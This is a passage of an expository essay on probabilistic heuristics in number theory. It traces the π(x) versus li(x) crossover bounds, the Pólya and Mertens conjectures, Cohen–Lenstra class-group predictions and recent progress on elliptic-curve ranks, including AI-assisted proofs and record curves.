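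In 1914 J. E. Littlewood proved that π(x) overtakes li(x) infinitely often. A zero off the critical line would make π(x) swing far to both sides of li(x). Littlewood showed that even if the Riemann hypothesis is true, each side's lead reaches a fixed multiple of

√x × (ln ln ln x) / ln x

for arbitrarily large x. The triple logarithm is only 1.3 at x = 10¹⁹ and 1.9 at 10³¹⁶. Granville and Martin quote Daniel Shanks's remark that it "goes to infinity with great dignity".

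Littlewood's proof did not show where the first crossover is. In 1933 Stanley Skewes showed, assuming the Riemann hypothesis, that it comes before e^(e^(e^79)), as *Fun With Very Large Numbers* (2011) recounts. This bound, about 10^(10^(10^34)), became famous as Skewes's number. Some authors now use that name for the first crossover itself. His 1955 bound did not need the hypothesis but was larger, at about 10^(10^(10^964)). The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has made the 1933 bound unconditional, but mathematicians had already found much smaller bounds.

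Sherman Lehman lowered the bound to 1.65 × 10¹¹⁶⁵ in 1966. According to *The Skewes number for twin primes* (2011), he found a stretch of more than 10⁵⁰⁰ consecutive whole numbers for which π(x) exceeds li(x). Around 2000, Carter Bays and Richard Hudson used the first million pairs of zeta zeros to locate a crossover near 1.398 × 10³¹⁶. Kuok Fai Chao and Roger Plymen then proved, in *A new bound for the smallest x with π(x) > li(x)*, that π(x) exceeds li(x) there for at least 10¹⁵⁴ consecutive whole numbers.

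Nobody knows whether that crossover is the first. *New bounds in R.S. Lehman's estimates for the difference π(x) − li(x)* (2025) lists other places where Bays and Hudson thought π(x) might briefly exceed li(x), near 10¹⁷⁶, 10¹⁷⁹, 10¹⁹⁰, 10²⁶⁰ and 10²⁹⁸. There is no crossover below 10¹⁹, a result that plusbeauxjours' *If the Riemann Hypothesis Is Proved, What Changes?* credits to Jan Büthe.

### Pólya's conjecture

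Pólya made his conjecture in 1919, when the numerical evidence included values of L(x) for x up to 1,500, according to *The Distribution of Weighted Sums of the Liouville Function and Pólya's Conjecture* (2011). C. B. Haselgrove disproved it in 1958 using computed zeros of the zeta function. His calculation pointed to an exception near 1.8 × 10³⁶¹. Two years later, Lehman found a much smaller one at 906,180,359, and Minoru Tanaka later showed that the smallest is 906,150,257.

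A modern computer can check that many numbers quickly. If nobody had tested Pólya's conjecture before computers, it would have been a short-lived guess.

### The Mertens conjecture

Thomas Stieltjes stated the conjecture in an 1885 letter to Charles Hermite, and Franz Mertens published it in 1897 with a hand-calculated table of M(x) up to 10,000. Robert von Sterneck later calculated selected values of M(x) for x up to 5 million and proposed that the bound could be halved to ½√x for all x above 200. *Practical Computations of the Mertens Function* (2026) tells this history.

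Von Sterneck's stronger bound fails at x = 7,766,842,813, if not earlier. M(x) is 50,286 there, or 0.57√x. The largest known value of |M(x)|/√x is about 0.586, near x = 1.16 × 10¹⁹. *Bounds of the Mertens Function* (2020) credits this record to Kuznetsov.

Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved the original conjecture in 1985 without finding an exception. They proved that M(x)/√x rises above 1.06 and falls below −1.009 infinitely often. Hurst's *Computations of the Mertens Function and Improved Bounds on the Mertens Conjecture* (2016) extends these bounds to 1.826 and −1.837, using the same techniques with newer algorithms and hardware. Hurst also computed M(x) for every x up to 10¹⁶ and found no exception.

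Other researchers have lowered the upper limit on the first exception. Rozmarynowycz and Kim (2023), in *A new upper bound on the smallest counterexample to the Mertens conjecture*, reduced it from e^(1.59 × 10⁴⁰) to e^(1.017 × 10²⁹). *On counterexamples to the Mertens conjecture* (2025) reduced it to about e^(1.96 × 10¹⁹), a number with more than eight billion billion digits.

### Sums of waves

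All three quantities are sums of waves, with one wave for each pair of zeta zeros. For the primes, Granville and Martin give the approximate formula

(li(x) − π(x)) / (√x/ln x) ≈ 1 + 2 × [sin(γ₁ ln x)/γ₁ + sin(γ₂ ln x)/γ₂ + …],

where γ₁, γ₂ and so on are the heights of the zeros above the real axis. The formula depends on the Riemann hypothesis, so it now has a proof behind it.

The 1 at the start is li(x)'s average lead. It comes from the squares of primes, because li(x) estimates the number of primes up to x plus half the number of prime squares up to x, plus some smaller terms. Half the number of prime squares is about √x/ln x.

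The wave from the lowest zero, with γ₁ = 14.13, has a height of 2/γ₁, or 0.14, and completes a cycle each time x grows by 56%. The other waves are lower and faster. When x is 10¹⁸, 10¹⁹, 10²⁰, 10²¹ and 10²², the left side of the formula is 0.91, 1.38, 1.03, 0.91 and 0.98. So the amount by which li(x) exceeds the number of primes up to x keeps growing, but not relative to the waves that could make it negative.

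L(x)/√x and M(x)/√x have similar formulas, provided that no zero of ζ is repeated, as mathematicians expect. L(x)/√x varies around 1/ζ(½), which is about −0.68. The wave from the lowest zero of ζ has a height of about 0.35, enough to cover half the distance from −0.68 to 0. The corresponding wave in the prime race covers only a seventh of the distance, so it makes sense that Pólya's conjecture failed so much sooner. M(x)/√x varies around 0, with a typical size of 0.17, and would have to reach 1 or −1 to break the Mertens conjecture.

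The formulas also show why the numerical evidence was weaker than it looked. The waves depend on ln x, so checking ten times as many numbers adds only about five cycles of the slowest wave. The 1,500 values Pólya checked covered 16 cycles, the 10,000 Mertens checked covered 21, and a check up to 10¹⁹ covers 98.

### Why it takes so long for waves to line up

If we take only the waves from the lowest k zeros, their sum is at least 95% of its maximum whenever each wave is within a twentieth of a cycle of its peak, on either side. Each wave is that close to its peak a tenth of the time, measured in ln x. If the waves' phases (their positions in the cycle) are independent, all k waves are that close at once only 10⁻ᵏ of the time.

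| Number of waves | Share of the time that all are near their peaks | Factor by which x grows between alignments (average taken in ln x) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | about 34,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | about 10²²¹ |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | about 10^8,000,000 |

In the prime race, the heights of the first 20 waves add up to only 0.98, so they could not erase li(x)'s average lead even if they aligned perfectly. A crossover depends on many more waves, but it can happen as early as 10³¹⁶ because most of them only have to push in the same direction.

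The total height of all the waves is infinite, so they can exceed any fixed bound if enough of them line up. Whether they can line up depends on whether their phases are independent. For example, cos a + cos b − cos(a + b) combines three waves of height 1, but its value never exceeds 1.5 because the third angle is the sum of the other two. If the three angles were unrelated, it could reach 3.

The linear independence conjecture states that no combination of the heights of the zeta zeros with integer coefficients equals zero, unless all the coefficients are zero. If this is true, then by an equidistribution theorem, any finite set of the phases behaves in the long run like independent random angles. The random model of the phases is much better justified than Cramér's model of the primes, since it depends on only one unproved statement about the zeros.

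In 1942 A. E. Ingham showed that Pólya's conjecture would require linear relations among the heights of the zeros, as would any fixed bound on M(x)/√x, however large. Nobody had found such a relation or a reason for one to exist.

The later disproofs found alignments directly, so they did not have to assume independence. Odlyzko and te Riele looked for a value of ln x at which many waves are near their peaks at once. They turned this into a problem of finding short vectors in a high-dimensional grid, and the LLL algorithm had recently made this fast. Ingham had shown that if a suitably weighted sum of finitely many waves reaches some height once, M(x)/√x must come arbitrarily close to that height, or exceed it, infinitely often. So Odlyzko and te Riele could prove that exceptions exist without computing M(x) at any of them.

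### How often li(x) is ahead

In 1994, Michael Rubinstein and Peter Sarnak calculated how often π(x) should exceed li(x).

They had to choose what "how often" means. The share of whole numbers up to X at which π(x) leads is the obvious measure, but in races like this it need not approach a fixed value as X grows. Granville and Martin describe a race between primes that leave remainder 3 and primes that leave remainder 1 on division by 4. The remainder-3 primes are usually ahead, and in 1962 Stanisław Knapowski and Paul Turán conjectured that the share of whole numbers at which they lead tends to 100%. Jerzy Kaczorowski and Sarnak independently disproved this and showed that the share keeps fluctuating. If the remainder-1 primes take the lead and hold it while x grows by 3%, they have led at no less than about 3% of all whole numbers so far, whatever happened before.

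Rubinstein and Sarnak instead used logarithmic density, which gives each number x a weight of 1/x. The numbers from 10⁶ to 10⁷ then have the same total weight as those from 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹, which suits waves that depend on ln x. They found that li(x) is larger for a share of 0.99999973… and π(x) for the remaining 0.00000026 or so.

We can roughly check this figure. If the phases are independent, the variances of the waves add, and the lead in the formula has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of about 0.215. A crossover needs the lead to fall 4.65 standard deviations below its average, which would have a probability of about 1.6 in a million under a bell curve. Rubinstein and Sarnak's figure is about a sixth of this, which makes sense because the largest waves have limited heights, so extreme values are rarer than in a bell curve.

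If π(x) led for exactly this share of the scale up to 10³¹⁶, its leads would together fit into an interval over which x grows by 0.02%. Computations up to 10¹⁹ were therefore unlikely to find a lead.

The race between remainders is easier to test because its lead changes much more often. By Rubinstein and Sarnak's method, the remainder-1 primes should lead for 0.41% of the logarithmic scale. Granville and Martin list every period up to 20 billion that contains such a lead, and together these make up at most 0.33% of the scale. The two figures agree reasonably well, given that there are only six periods. Bays and Hudson also used the waves to predict that the lead would next change near 1.4898 × 10¹², and a search found the change at 1,488,478,427,089.

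Rubinstein and Sarnak assumed the generalised Riemann hypothesis and linear independence. For the race between π(x) and li(x), the ordinary Riemann hypothesis is enough in place of the generalised one, and Alpöge's proof covers both versions of the hypothesis. Linear independence is still a conjecture. *On the Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function with Two Ordinate Shifts* (January 2026) takes a small step towards it by proving that zeros shifted by two particular amounts do not coincide with other zeros in certain ranges.

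Rubinstein and Sarnak assumed only the generalised Riemann hypothesis when they proved that the leads have a long-run distribution on the logarithmic scale, so that result is now unconditional. The value 0.99999973 still depends on linear independence, though a few relations among very high zeros would probably hardly change it, because the lowest zeros contribute most. For races between remainders, *Chebyshev's bias without linear independence* (2025) avoids the assumption by weighting primes differently, but it explains a bias in the weighted counts, not the original ones.

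### Who expected the exceptions

People's predictions at the time only partly support the claim that the data misled them in all three cases while a random model gave the right answer.

Nobody seems to have predicted Littlewood's result. Riemann's work of 1859 contained the waves, but Granville and Martin describe the 1914 theorem as quite surprising at the time. Cramér's random set came 22 years later, and would have been a poor guide anyway. Its count typically differs from li(x) by about √(x/ln x), which at 10²² is seven times the actual gap between li(x) and the prime count, and is as likely to be above li(x) as below it. The model correctly implies that the two counts overtake each other, but gives no reason for li(x) to stay ahead for so long.

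Ingham deserves credit for anticipating the failure of Pólya's conjecture, because his argument against it came 16 years before Haselgrove announced a disproof. *The Distribution of Weighted Sums of the Liouville Function and Pólya's Conjecture* says the announcement "came as no major surprise" because of Ingham's argument.

Mathematicians made predictions on both sides before the Mertens conjecture failed. Stieltjes claimed in 1885 to have proved that M(x)/√x stays within some fixed bound, and Mertens and von Sterneck extrapolated from their tables that it would. Ingham showed in 1942 that no such bound exists if the zeros are linearly independent. In 1968, Good and Churchhouse used Denjoy's coin-toss model to conjecture that the largest values of |M(x)| grow like 1.1√(x ln ln x), which eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of √x.

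*Randomness of Mobius coefficents and brownian motion* (2021) similarly says that the failure of the Mertens conjecture is hardly surprising, because sums of random signs outgrow √x. However, it was written with hindsight, 36 years after the disproof, and the coin model overestimates the size of M(x). The model gives |M(x)| about a 20% chance of exceeding √x at any given large x, so someone who took it literally would have expected Mertens to find exceptions in his own table. The independent-phase model explains both why the exceptions exist and why they are so rare.

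Even people who expected an exception had trouble predicting where it would be. Tadej Kotnik and Jan van de Lune studied the peaks of |M(x)|/√x and suggested that they grow like ½√(ln ln ln x). This formula reaches 1 at about x = e^(5.15 × 10²³), so they conjectured that the first exception is near there. The 2025 bound puts an exception below about e^(1.96 × 10¹⁹), where their formula gives 0.97. An error of less than 3% in the predicted height made their estimate of ln x at least 26,000 times too large.

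## Predictions for whole families: class groups and elliptic curves

Pólya's conjecture and the Mertens conjecture each concern a single sequence. Other heuristics predict how often a property occurs across an infinite family of objects, so one model gives many frequencies to compare with tables of computed values. Number theorists have made and tested such predictions most thoroughly for quadratic fields and elliptic curves, using random matrices in both cases.

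### What a class group measures

Every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in exactly one way, but this can fail in larger number systems. Among the numbers a + b√−5, where a and b are whole numbers, 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5), and none of these four factors splits further. Mathematicians restored unique factorisation in the 19th century by factoring into ideals, which are sets of numbers that behave like the multiples of a single number. Only some ideals actually consist of the multiples of a single number.

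The class group sorts the ideals into classes. Two ideals are in the same class if multiplying one of them by a fixed number, possibly a fraction, gives the other. If there is only one class, factorisation is unique. The number of classes, called the class number, measures how far unique factorisation fails. It is 2 for the system with √−5.

Each positive squarefree d gives one such system, which lies inside an imaginary quadratic field. The class number grows roughly like √d, but the structure of the class group is much harder to predict. If class numbers behaved like random whole numbers, a third of them would be divisible by 3 and a fifth by 5. In the 1970s Duncan Buell computed about a million class groups and found that 43% of the class numbers were divisible by 3 and 23.5% by 5. Ellenberg (2026), in *Recent Progress around Cohen-Lenstra Heuristics*, describes how, in 1983, Henri Cohen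 and Hendrik Lenstra set out to explain this excess.

### One over the number of symmetries

Cohen and Lenstra's rule covers each odd prime ℓ separately. The ℓ-part of a class group consists of the elements that give the identity when combined with themselves some power of ℓ times. The class number is divisible by ℓ exactly when this part contains more than the identity. Under the rule, the probability of each possible ℓ-part is inversely proportional to its number of symmetries, the ways to rearrange its elements without changing how they combine.

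For example, the group with three elements works like a clock with the hours 0, 1 and 2. It has two symmetries, one that leaves everything in place and one that swaps 1 and 2. Of the two groups with nine elements, the nine-hour clock has 6 symmetries, and the group made from two separate three-hour clocks has 48.

Counting addition tables gives one reason to weight groups this way. The elements of a nine-element group can be labelled in 9! ways, and the number of different tables this produces is 9! divided by the group's number of symmetries. A table drawn at random from all such tables is therefore eight times as likely to describe the nine-hour clock as the pair of three-hour clocks.

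For ℓ = 3, the weights 1, 1/2, 1/6, 1/18, 1/48 and so on add up to 1.785. Dividing each weight by this total gives the predicted shares.

| 3-part of the class group | Symmetries | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| identity only | 1 | 56.0% |
| 3-hour clock | 2 | 28.0% |
| 9-hour clock | 6 | 9.3% |
| 27-hour clock | 18 | 3.1% |
| two 3-hour clocks | 48 | 1.2% |
| all others | | 2.4% |

So 44.0% of imaginary quadratic fields should have a class number divisible by 3. The same calculation gives 24.0% for 5.

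Eduardo Friedman and Lawrence Washington found another way to derive these numbers in 1989. Suppose that n ideal classes generate the group and that n relations among them determine it. The relations form an n × n matrix of whole numbers, and the 3-part is trivial exactly when the rows are independent modulo 3. If the entries are random, the first row is nonzero with probability 1 − 3⁻ⁿ. The second row avoids all multiples of the first with probability 1 − 3^−(n−1), and so on, until the last row succeeds with probability 1 − 1/3. As n grows, the product approaches

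(1 − 1/3) × (1 − 1/9) × (1 − 1/27) × … = 0.560.

The matrix also gives the average size of the 3-torsion, the set of elements whose cube is the identity. This size equals the number of vectors modulo 3 that the matrix sends to zero. The matrix always sends the zero vector to zero, and it sends each of the other 3ⁿ − 1 vectors to zero with probability 3⁻ⁿ, so the average approaches 2 as n grows. The same argument works for every odd prime.

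### How well the tables fit

The predictions of 44.0% and 24.0% are close to Buell's 43% and 23.5%. But with a million fields, chance would typically move the first figure by only 0.05 percentage points, so it does not explain the shortfall, which probably reflects slow convergence. Manjul Bhargava, Arul Shankar and Jacob Tsimerman later proved that the average size of the 3-torsion has a negative correction, which shrinks only like X^(−1/6) for fields up to size X.

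Cohen and Lenstra had seen the tables before they proposed the rule, so the match was not a forecast. But the rule has no adjustable constants, and it predicts much more than the two percentages that prompted it. For example, it predicts that the 3-part of a class group is cyclic 98% of the time, which explains why noncyclic class groups are so rare.

The rule also helps explain why some groups never occur as class groups of imaginary quadratic fields. *Missing class groups and class number statistics for imaginary quadratic fields* (2015) reports, from Mark Watkins's tables, that the product of three cyclic groups of order 3 is one of them. This group has 11,232 automorphisms, so the rule predicts that it should appear about once in every 729 class groups with 27 elements. Fewer than a hundred imaginary quadratic fields have class number 27, so its absence is unsurprising.

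Cohen and Lenstra used a different rule from the start for real quadratic fields, which contain the square root of a positive number, because the simple weights clearly disagreed with the data. They credit Benedict Gross with the explanation that a real field behaves as if its class group had one extra random relation. This divides each weight by the size of the group. The predicted share of fields with class number divisible by 3 then falls from 44% to 16%, and about three-quarters of real quadratic fields whose discriminant (a standard measure of a field's size) is prime should have unique factorisation. Number theorists still generally believe the last prediction, but nobody has proved it.

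### An attempt at disproof, and several proofs

In 2001 Jordan Ellenberg and colleagues set out to disprove the Cohen–Lenstra conjectures. The group believed there was "no real evidence that they're true", he recalls in the Harvard Gazette's *What it takes to solve math's toughest problems*. After failing to find evidence against the conjectures, he began trying to prove them.

Ellenberg, Akshay Venkatesh and Craig Westerland released a proof of a weaker version for function fields in 2009. These fields are built from polynomials over a finite field, like those that stood in for primes earlier. They posted a stronger result in 2012 but retracted it after a colleague found a problem in 2013. Motivated experts tried to disprove the conjectures and failed, which is modest evidence that the conjectures are true. The retraction doesn't count against the conjectures, because it concerned only one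 proof.

The Cohen–Lenstra distribution is equivalent to a list of predicted averages, such as the average of 2 for 3-torsion. Aaron Landesman and Ishan Levy have since gone much further, proving each average for all function fields whose finite field is large enough. The required size depends on the average, so they have proved only finitely many of the averages for any one finite field. In October 2026, *Cohen-Lenstra heuristics and vanishing of zeta functions for superelliptic curves* generalised the theorem of Ellenberg, Venkatesh and Westerland in another direction.

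For ordinary quadratic fields, the first proof came before the conjecture. In 1971, Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn showed that the 3-torsion in the class groups of imaginary quadratic fields has average size 2. A field whose class number is divisible by 3 has at least three 3-torsion elements, and any other field has one, so at most half of these fields can have a class number divisible by 3.

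The corresponding result for 5 took another 55 years. The best earlier bound, proved by Kannan Soundararajan in 2000, was too weak even to show that the average is finite, according to 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026). On 2 December 2026 Google DeepMind released a 191-page proof that the average size of the 5-torsion is exactly 2. Its Cogentic system, running on an internal version of Gemini 4, found the proof with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano. The main theorem has been checked in Lean.

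This is a better test of the rule than the 1971 theorem, since Cohen and Lenstra made the prediction 43 years before anyone could confirm it. It also gives an upper bound close to one of their percentages. A field whose class number is divisible by 5 has at least five 5-torsion elements, so with an average of 2, at most 25% of fields can have such a class number, and the predicted share is 24.0%.

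An average alone can't give a lower limit on the proportion of fields with torsion, because a tiny share of fields with enormous torsion could account for the whole average. DeepMind's second paper rules this out for the prime 3 by bounding the average of the squared size. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) reports that a positive proportion of both real and imaginary quadratic fields therefore have class numbers divisible by 3. The exact figure of 44% remains unproved.

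### The prime 2

The most complete theorem concerns ℓ = 2, the prime that Cohen and Lenstra left out. Ellenberg calls their rule "catastrophically false" for this prime. It fails because, as Gauss had already found, each additional prime that divides d roughly doubles the number of classes that give the identity when combined with themselves. Larger numbers tend to have more prime factors, so this count keeps growing on average and cannot follow a fixed distribution.

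Frank Gerth proposed fixing this in 1987 by looking only at the squares in the class group, meaning the classes obtained by combining a class with itself. Alexander Smith proved that the 2-part of this smaller group follows the Cohen–Lenstra distribution. In his theorem, the distribution comes from a chain of random steps. The first step is to draw a large random matrix of 0s and 1s and count the independent vectors it sends to zero. If there are r of them, the next step is to draw an r × r matrix and count again.

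The answer at the first step is zero with probability 28.9%, in which case the class group has no elements of order 4. If the answer is one, a 1 × 1 matrix with two equally likely values determines whether there is an element of order 8.

Ellenberg says that he and most others working on these problems had thought of the prime 2 as a side problem, even less tractable than the odd primes. The case of 2 turned out to be easier, because the 2-parts of the class groups of different quadratic fields are related. Nobody knows of a similar relation between the 3-parts.

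### Where the general rule failed

Cohen and Jacques Martinet extended the heuristics in 1987 to fields of every degree, over any starting field. This version turned out to be wrong in several ways.

Gunter Malle published one set of counterevidence in 2008. He computed the 3-parts of class groups for quadratic extensions of a field that contains a complex cube root of 1, and their frequencies did not match the predictions. Such roots of unity impose extra relations on the class group. In function fields, they pair the ℓ-torsion with itself, a structure that the random matrices lacked. Friedman and Washington had already restricted their function field version to cases without the relevant roots, as *The imaginary case of the nonabelian Cohen–Lenstra heuristics* (2025) explains. Will Sawin and Melanie Matchett Wood found a convincing correction for other number fields in 2023.

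Bartel and Lenstra (2020), in *On class groups of random number fields*, disproved the general heuristics in two ways. The first problem is the order of counting. Each cyclic quartic field, a type of field of degree 4, contains a quadratic field. If one lists cyclic quartic fields by discriminant, a fixed positive share contain the same quadratic field, however far the list goes, so any peculiarity in that quadratic field's class group affects the whole average. The second problem appears when a prediction involves infinitely many primes ℓ at once.

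Weitong Wang and Wood fixed both problems in 2021. They limited the conjecture to finitely many primes at a time and ordered fields by the product of their ramified primes, which are the primes that divide the discriminant. This order does not seem to favour any one subfield. They also showed that the symmetries to count are those of a slightly richer structure than the class group. With these changes, the probability is again inversely proportional to the number of symmetries.

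We should be a little suspicious of a principle that has survived every failure, and "weight by one over the number of symmetries" is almost impossible to refute if people may choose the structure after seeing the data. The specific conjectures are refutable, and work by Malle and by Bartel and Lenstra has refuted some of them. The original conjecture for odd primes and imaginary quadratic fields has needed no repair since 1983. Cohen and Martinet had much less data for the general version when they proposed it.

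### Elliptic curves and their ranks

An elliptic curve is an equation of the form y² = x³ + Ax + B, where the right side has no repeated root. The question is which of its points are rational, meaning both coordinates are whole numbers or fractions. A line through two rational points usually meets the curve at a third rational point, and the tangent at a rational point can also produce a new one. For example, (1, 3) lies on y² = x³ + 8, and the tangent there meets the curve again at (−7/4, 13/8).

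Louis Mordell proved in 1922 that finitely many starting points are enough to reach all the others in this way. The rank is the number of independent starting points that each lead to infinitely many others. Nautilus' *New Proof Shows Infinite Curves Come in Two Types* gives the examples of y² = x³ + 1, which has five rational points and rank 0, and y² = x³ + 8, which has infinitely many and rank 1.

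No known method is certain to find the rank of every curve. Independent points give a lower bound. Selmer groups give an upper bound. These are finite, computable groups that count the genuine points together with some false candidates. Voight's *Experiments and expectations in computational algebra* (2026) gives the example y² = x³ + 181347x + 893478390. The 2-Selmer group allows a rank of up to 3, and a calculation with the 4-Selmer group lowers this to 1. Each curve also has a sign, +1 or −1, which should determine whether its rank is even or odd. For this curve the sign indicates an odd rank, so the rank should be 1.

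### Half rank 0 and half rank 1

Dorian Goldfeld conjectured in 1979 that among the quadratic twists of a single elliptic curve, such as the curves cy² = x³ − x for different c, half have rank 0 and half have rank 1. Nicholas Katz and Peter Sarnak later used random matrices to support the same split, and number theorists came to expect it for all elliptic curves. They reasoned that the two signs should be equally common and that a curve should have no more independent points than its sign requires, which would make the average rank 1/2.

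Early tables looked very different. In 1990 Armand Brumer and Oisín McGuinness published data for about 310,000 curves. The curves' average rank was close to 1, and about a fifth had rank 2. Two years later Brumer wrote that the available data did not rule out a positive proportion of curves with rank at least r, for every r.

The first sign of a change came in 2016, when Jennifer Balakrishnan and colleagues published results from a larger database of about 239 million curves, ordered by height (the larger of 4|A|³ and 27B²). The average rank rose at first, levelled off at around 0.9 and then began to fall.

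By then Bhargava and Shankar had proved that the average cannot stay that high. They showed that the average size of the 2-Selmer group is 3. If this group has size 2ˢ, the rank is at most s. Since 2ˢ is at least 2s for every whole number s, the average of s is at most 3/2, and so is the average rank. Using the 5-Selmer group instead, they lowered the bound to 0.885.

This method can't bring the bound on the average rank down to 1/2 with any one Selmer group. Each type probably has many false candidates for a positive proportion of curves, so the method also can't show that almost no curves have rank 2 or more. Smith proved that the share of quadratic twists with rank 2 or more tends to zero. He did this by controlling the 4-, 8-, 16- and all higher 2-power Selmer groups together, using a chain of random matrices much like the one for class groups.

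MathWorld's *Elliptic Curve Rank* lists two further steps from 2026. Smith's work and a June paper by Smith and Peter Koymans together imply that the average rank of the twists of any fixed curve is at most 1/2 in the long run. In November, Ashay Burungale and Ye Tian proved for some curves that exactly half the twists have analytic rank 0, which implies rank 0. There is still no general proof that the twists allowed to have rank 1 do have it.

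The same expectation applies to the older question of which whole numbers are sums of two rational cubes. The answer for each number depends on the rank of a related elliptic curve, so about half of all whole numbers should be such sums. Koymans and Smith proved in 2024 that at least 31.95% are not.

### A model in which ranks are bounded

Even if curves of rank 2 and above make up 0% of all elliptic curves, there could still be infinitely many of each rank. *A heuristic for boundedness of ranks of elliptic curves* (Park, Poonen and colleagues, 2016) proposes a random model that predicts how quickly these curves become rarer.

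The model replaces each curve with a random alternating matrix, which has zeros on the diagonal and entries of opposite sign in positions mirrored across it. The rank of the curve corresponds to the number of independent vectors that the matrix sends to zero. For an n × n alternating matrix, this number is even if n is even and odd if n is odd. It is usually as small as possible, which means 0 for even n and 1 for odd n. Choosing an even or odd n with equal probability therefore reproduces the 50–50 split.

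To make higher ranks possible, the model uses whole-number entries up to a limit X that depends on the height H of the curve.

1. Park and colleagues set X and n so that Xⁿ is about H^(1/12). With this choice, the matrices also predict the right average size for the Shafarevich–Tate group, which is the source of the false candidates in Selmer groups.
2. They proved that such a matrix then gives rank r or more with probability about H^(−(r−1)/24). Every additional rank beyond 1 lowers the chance by a factor of H^(1/24).
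3. There are about H^(20/24) curves with height up to H. The expected number with rank at least r is therefore about H^((21−r)/24).

The exponent is positive up to r = 20 and zero at r = 21. For larger r, the expected total is finite, as in the argument about Fermat primes, so in the model, with probability 1, only finitely many curves have rank above 21.

The second step also explains why the tables were misleading. At H = 2.7 × 10¹⁰, where the database of 239 million curves ends, H^(−1/24) is still 0.37. It falls to 0.01 only at H = 10⁴⁸. These figures ignore slowly changing factors, but they show that rank 2 curves can make up a large share of the tables even if their share tends to zero as H grows.

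The existence of a bound is more secure than the threshold of 21. Any positive exponent in the first step gives some bound, but replacing 1/12 with 1/18 would change the threshold to 31. Park and colleagues note that a suitable square matrix arises naturally from the arithmetic of a quadratic field, but they know of no natural alternating matrix for an elliptic curve. They chose the simplest model that described the rank and the Shafarevich–Tate group together.

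### How opinion moved

Park and colleagues trace how expert opinion has changed on whether the ranks of elliptic curves are bounded. André Néron considered a bound probable in 1950. J. W. S. Cassels called the idea implausible in 1966, John Tate guessed in 1974 that there was no bound, and Brumer wrote in 1992 that people believed ranks to be unbounded. Two likely reasons for the shift are that mathematicians had constructed elliptic curves of unbounded rank over function fields and that the record rank over the rational numbers kept rising.

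Several heuristics have since strengthened the case for a bound. Andrew Granville estimated how many whole-number solutions a family of curves should have, and noticed that a single curve of very high rank would have more solutions than the estimate for the whole family. Watkins found that similar ideas also lead to a limit of 21. The agreement is encouraging because the two methods seem unrelated. However, an earlier heuristic by Karl Rubin and Alice Silverberg gave a limit of 8 for the twists of any curve, which was already known to fail for some curves.

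Heuristics on the other side also differ from each other. Douglas Ulmer conjectured that the highest ranks grow like ln N/ln ln N, where N is the curve's conductor, another measure of its size. David Farmer, Steven Gonek and Christopher Hughes suggested √(ln N × ln ln N), which is much smaller for large enough N.

In *New rank records for elliptic curves having rational torsion* (2020), Noam Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun described the two sides as "competing folklore conjectures" and said that the new models had strengthened the case for a bound. Their account suggests a shift from near consensus to open disagreement, but nobody seems to have measured how many experts changed their minds.

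### The record curves

After Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, nobody improved the record for 18 years. Quanta Magazine (2024) asked whether the gap reflected a limit on rank or just the difficulty of the search. The record has since risen four times.

| Rank at least | Announced | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | 2006 | Elkies |
| 29 | August 2024 | Elkies and Klagsbrun |
| 30 | August 2026 | Claude, with Levent Alpöge and Ava Howell |
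| 31 | August 2026 | Claude, with Alpöge and Howell |
| 32 | October 2026 | Elkies, Klagsbrun and Samuel Li |

Elkies and Klagsbrun had also found a curve of rank at least 30 in September 2025 but did not announce it until August 2026. *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve* (Bischoff, 2026) reports that Alpöge and Howell used an internal version of Claude and a relatively simple prompt, and reached ranks 30 and 31 within days of each other. The University of Zagreb's *Rank ≥ 32* (2026) page lists the current record-holder with its 32 independent points. On Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) noted that the curve's rank is exactly 32 if two standard conjectures hold. One of these is a version of the generalised Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge's proof for Dirichlet L-functions does not cover.

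Curves of higher rank did exist, so the long gap came from the difficulty of finding them. By the same reasoning, the recent records are only weak evidence that ranks are unbounded.

None of these curves contradicts the prediction of Park and colleagues, which allows finitely many exceptions of any rank. But the model does not explain them either. The rank 31 curve has height about 10²⁰³, according to the Elliptic Curve Rank Leaderboard's *curve #302* page. Taken literally, the model's formula gives about 10⁻⁸⁵ as the expected number of curves of rank 31 or more at that height or above. The formula leaves out some slowly varying factors, but they seem unlikely to account for such a large difference.

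A better explanation is that people look for record curves in special families where nearly every curve already has high rank, rather than sampling at random. The rank 29 curve came from a family with rank at least 17, and searchers then found 12 more independent points on the curve (Simons Collaboration, *Record breaking elliptic curve!*, 2024).

Elkies has objected that the case for a bound is not convincing until someone refines the model to predict ranks within such families. Park and colleagues quote the objection and suggest a refinement in which extra ranks in a family are about as rare as the same ranks among all curves. Under this refinement, a curve as large as the rank 31 example would still have only about a 10⁻⁹³ chance of 12 extra ranks. I take this as a sign that the formulas, which describe the limit as H grows, are of little use for curves of the size people can search. It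 also means the model's prediction about special families is largely untested.

The records fit unbounded ranks just as well. The rank 30 curve of Elkies and Klagsbrun has a conductor N with ln N of about 305, and the formula of Farmer, Gonek and Hughes gives a maximum rank of about 42 for conductors of that size.

An infinite family of curves with rank at least 22 would refute the limit of 21. Elkies has an infinite family with rank at least 19, which the model allows. No finite list of records can refute boundedness itself, because that would require showing that ranks exceed every limit. Larger databases could also count against the model if the shares of ranks 2, 3 and 4 did not keep shrinking at the predicted relative rates.

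The model implies that every exact rank from 0 to 20 occurs infinitely often, but mathematicians have proved this for only a few ranks. Koymans (2026), in *Elliptic curves of rank one*, notes that until recently they had proved it only for ranks 0 and 1. In February 2026, *On the infinitude of elliptic curves over a number field* extended the list to rank 4.

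## Which whole numbers appear: sums of three cubes and circle packings

A prediction about proportions can be true despite exceptions, because a property can hold for 100% of a family in the long run and still fail for some members. Stricter conjectures state that every whole number, or every large enough one, appears in a certain list unless a local obstruction rules it out. Random models supported two such conjectures, one about sums of three cubes and one about the sizes of circles in a packing. The first has held up so far, but the second was disproved in 2023.

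### Why some sums of three cubes are so hard to find

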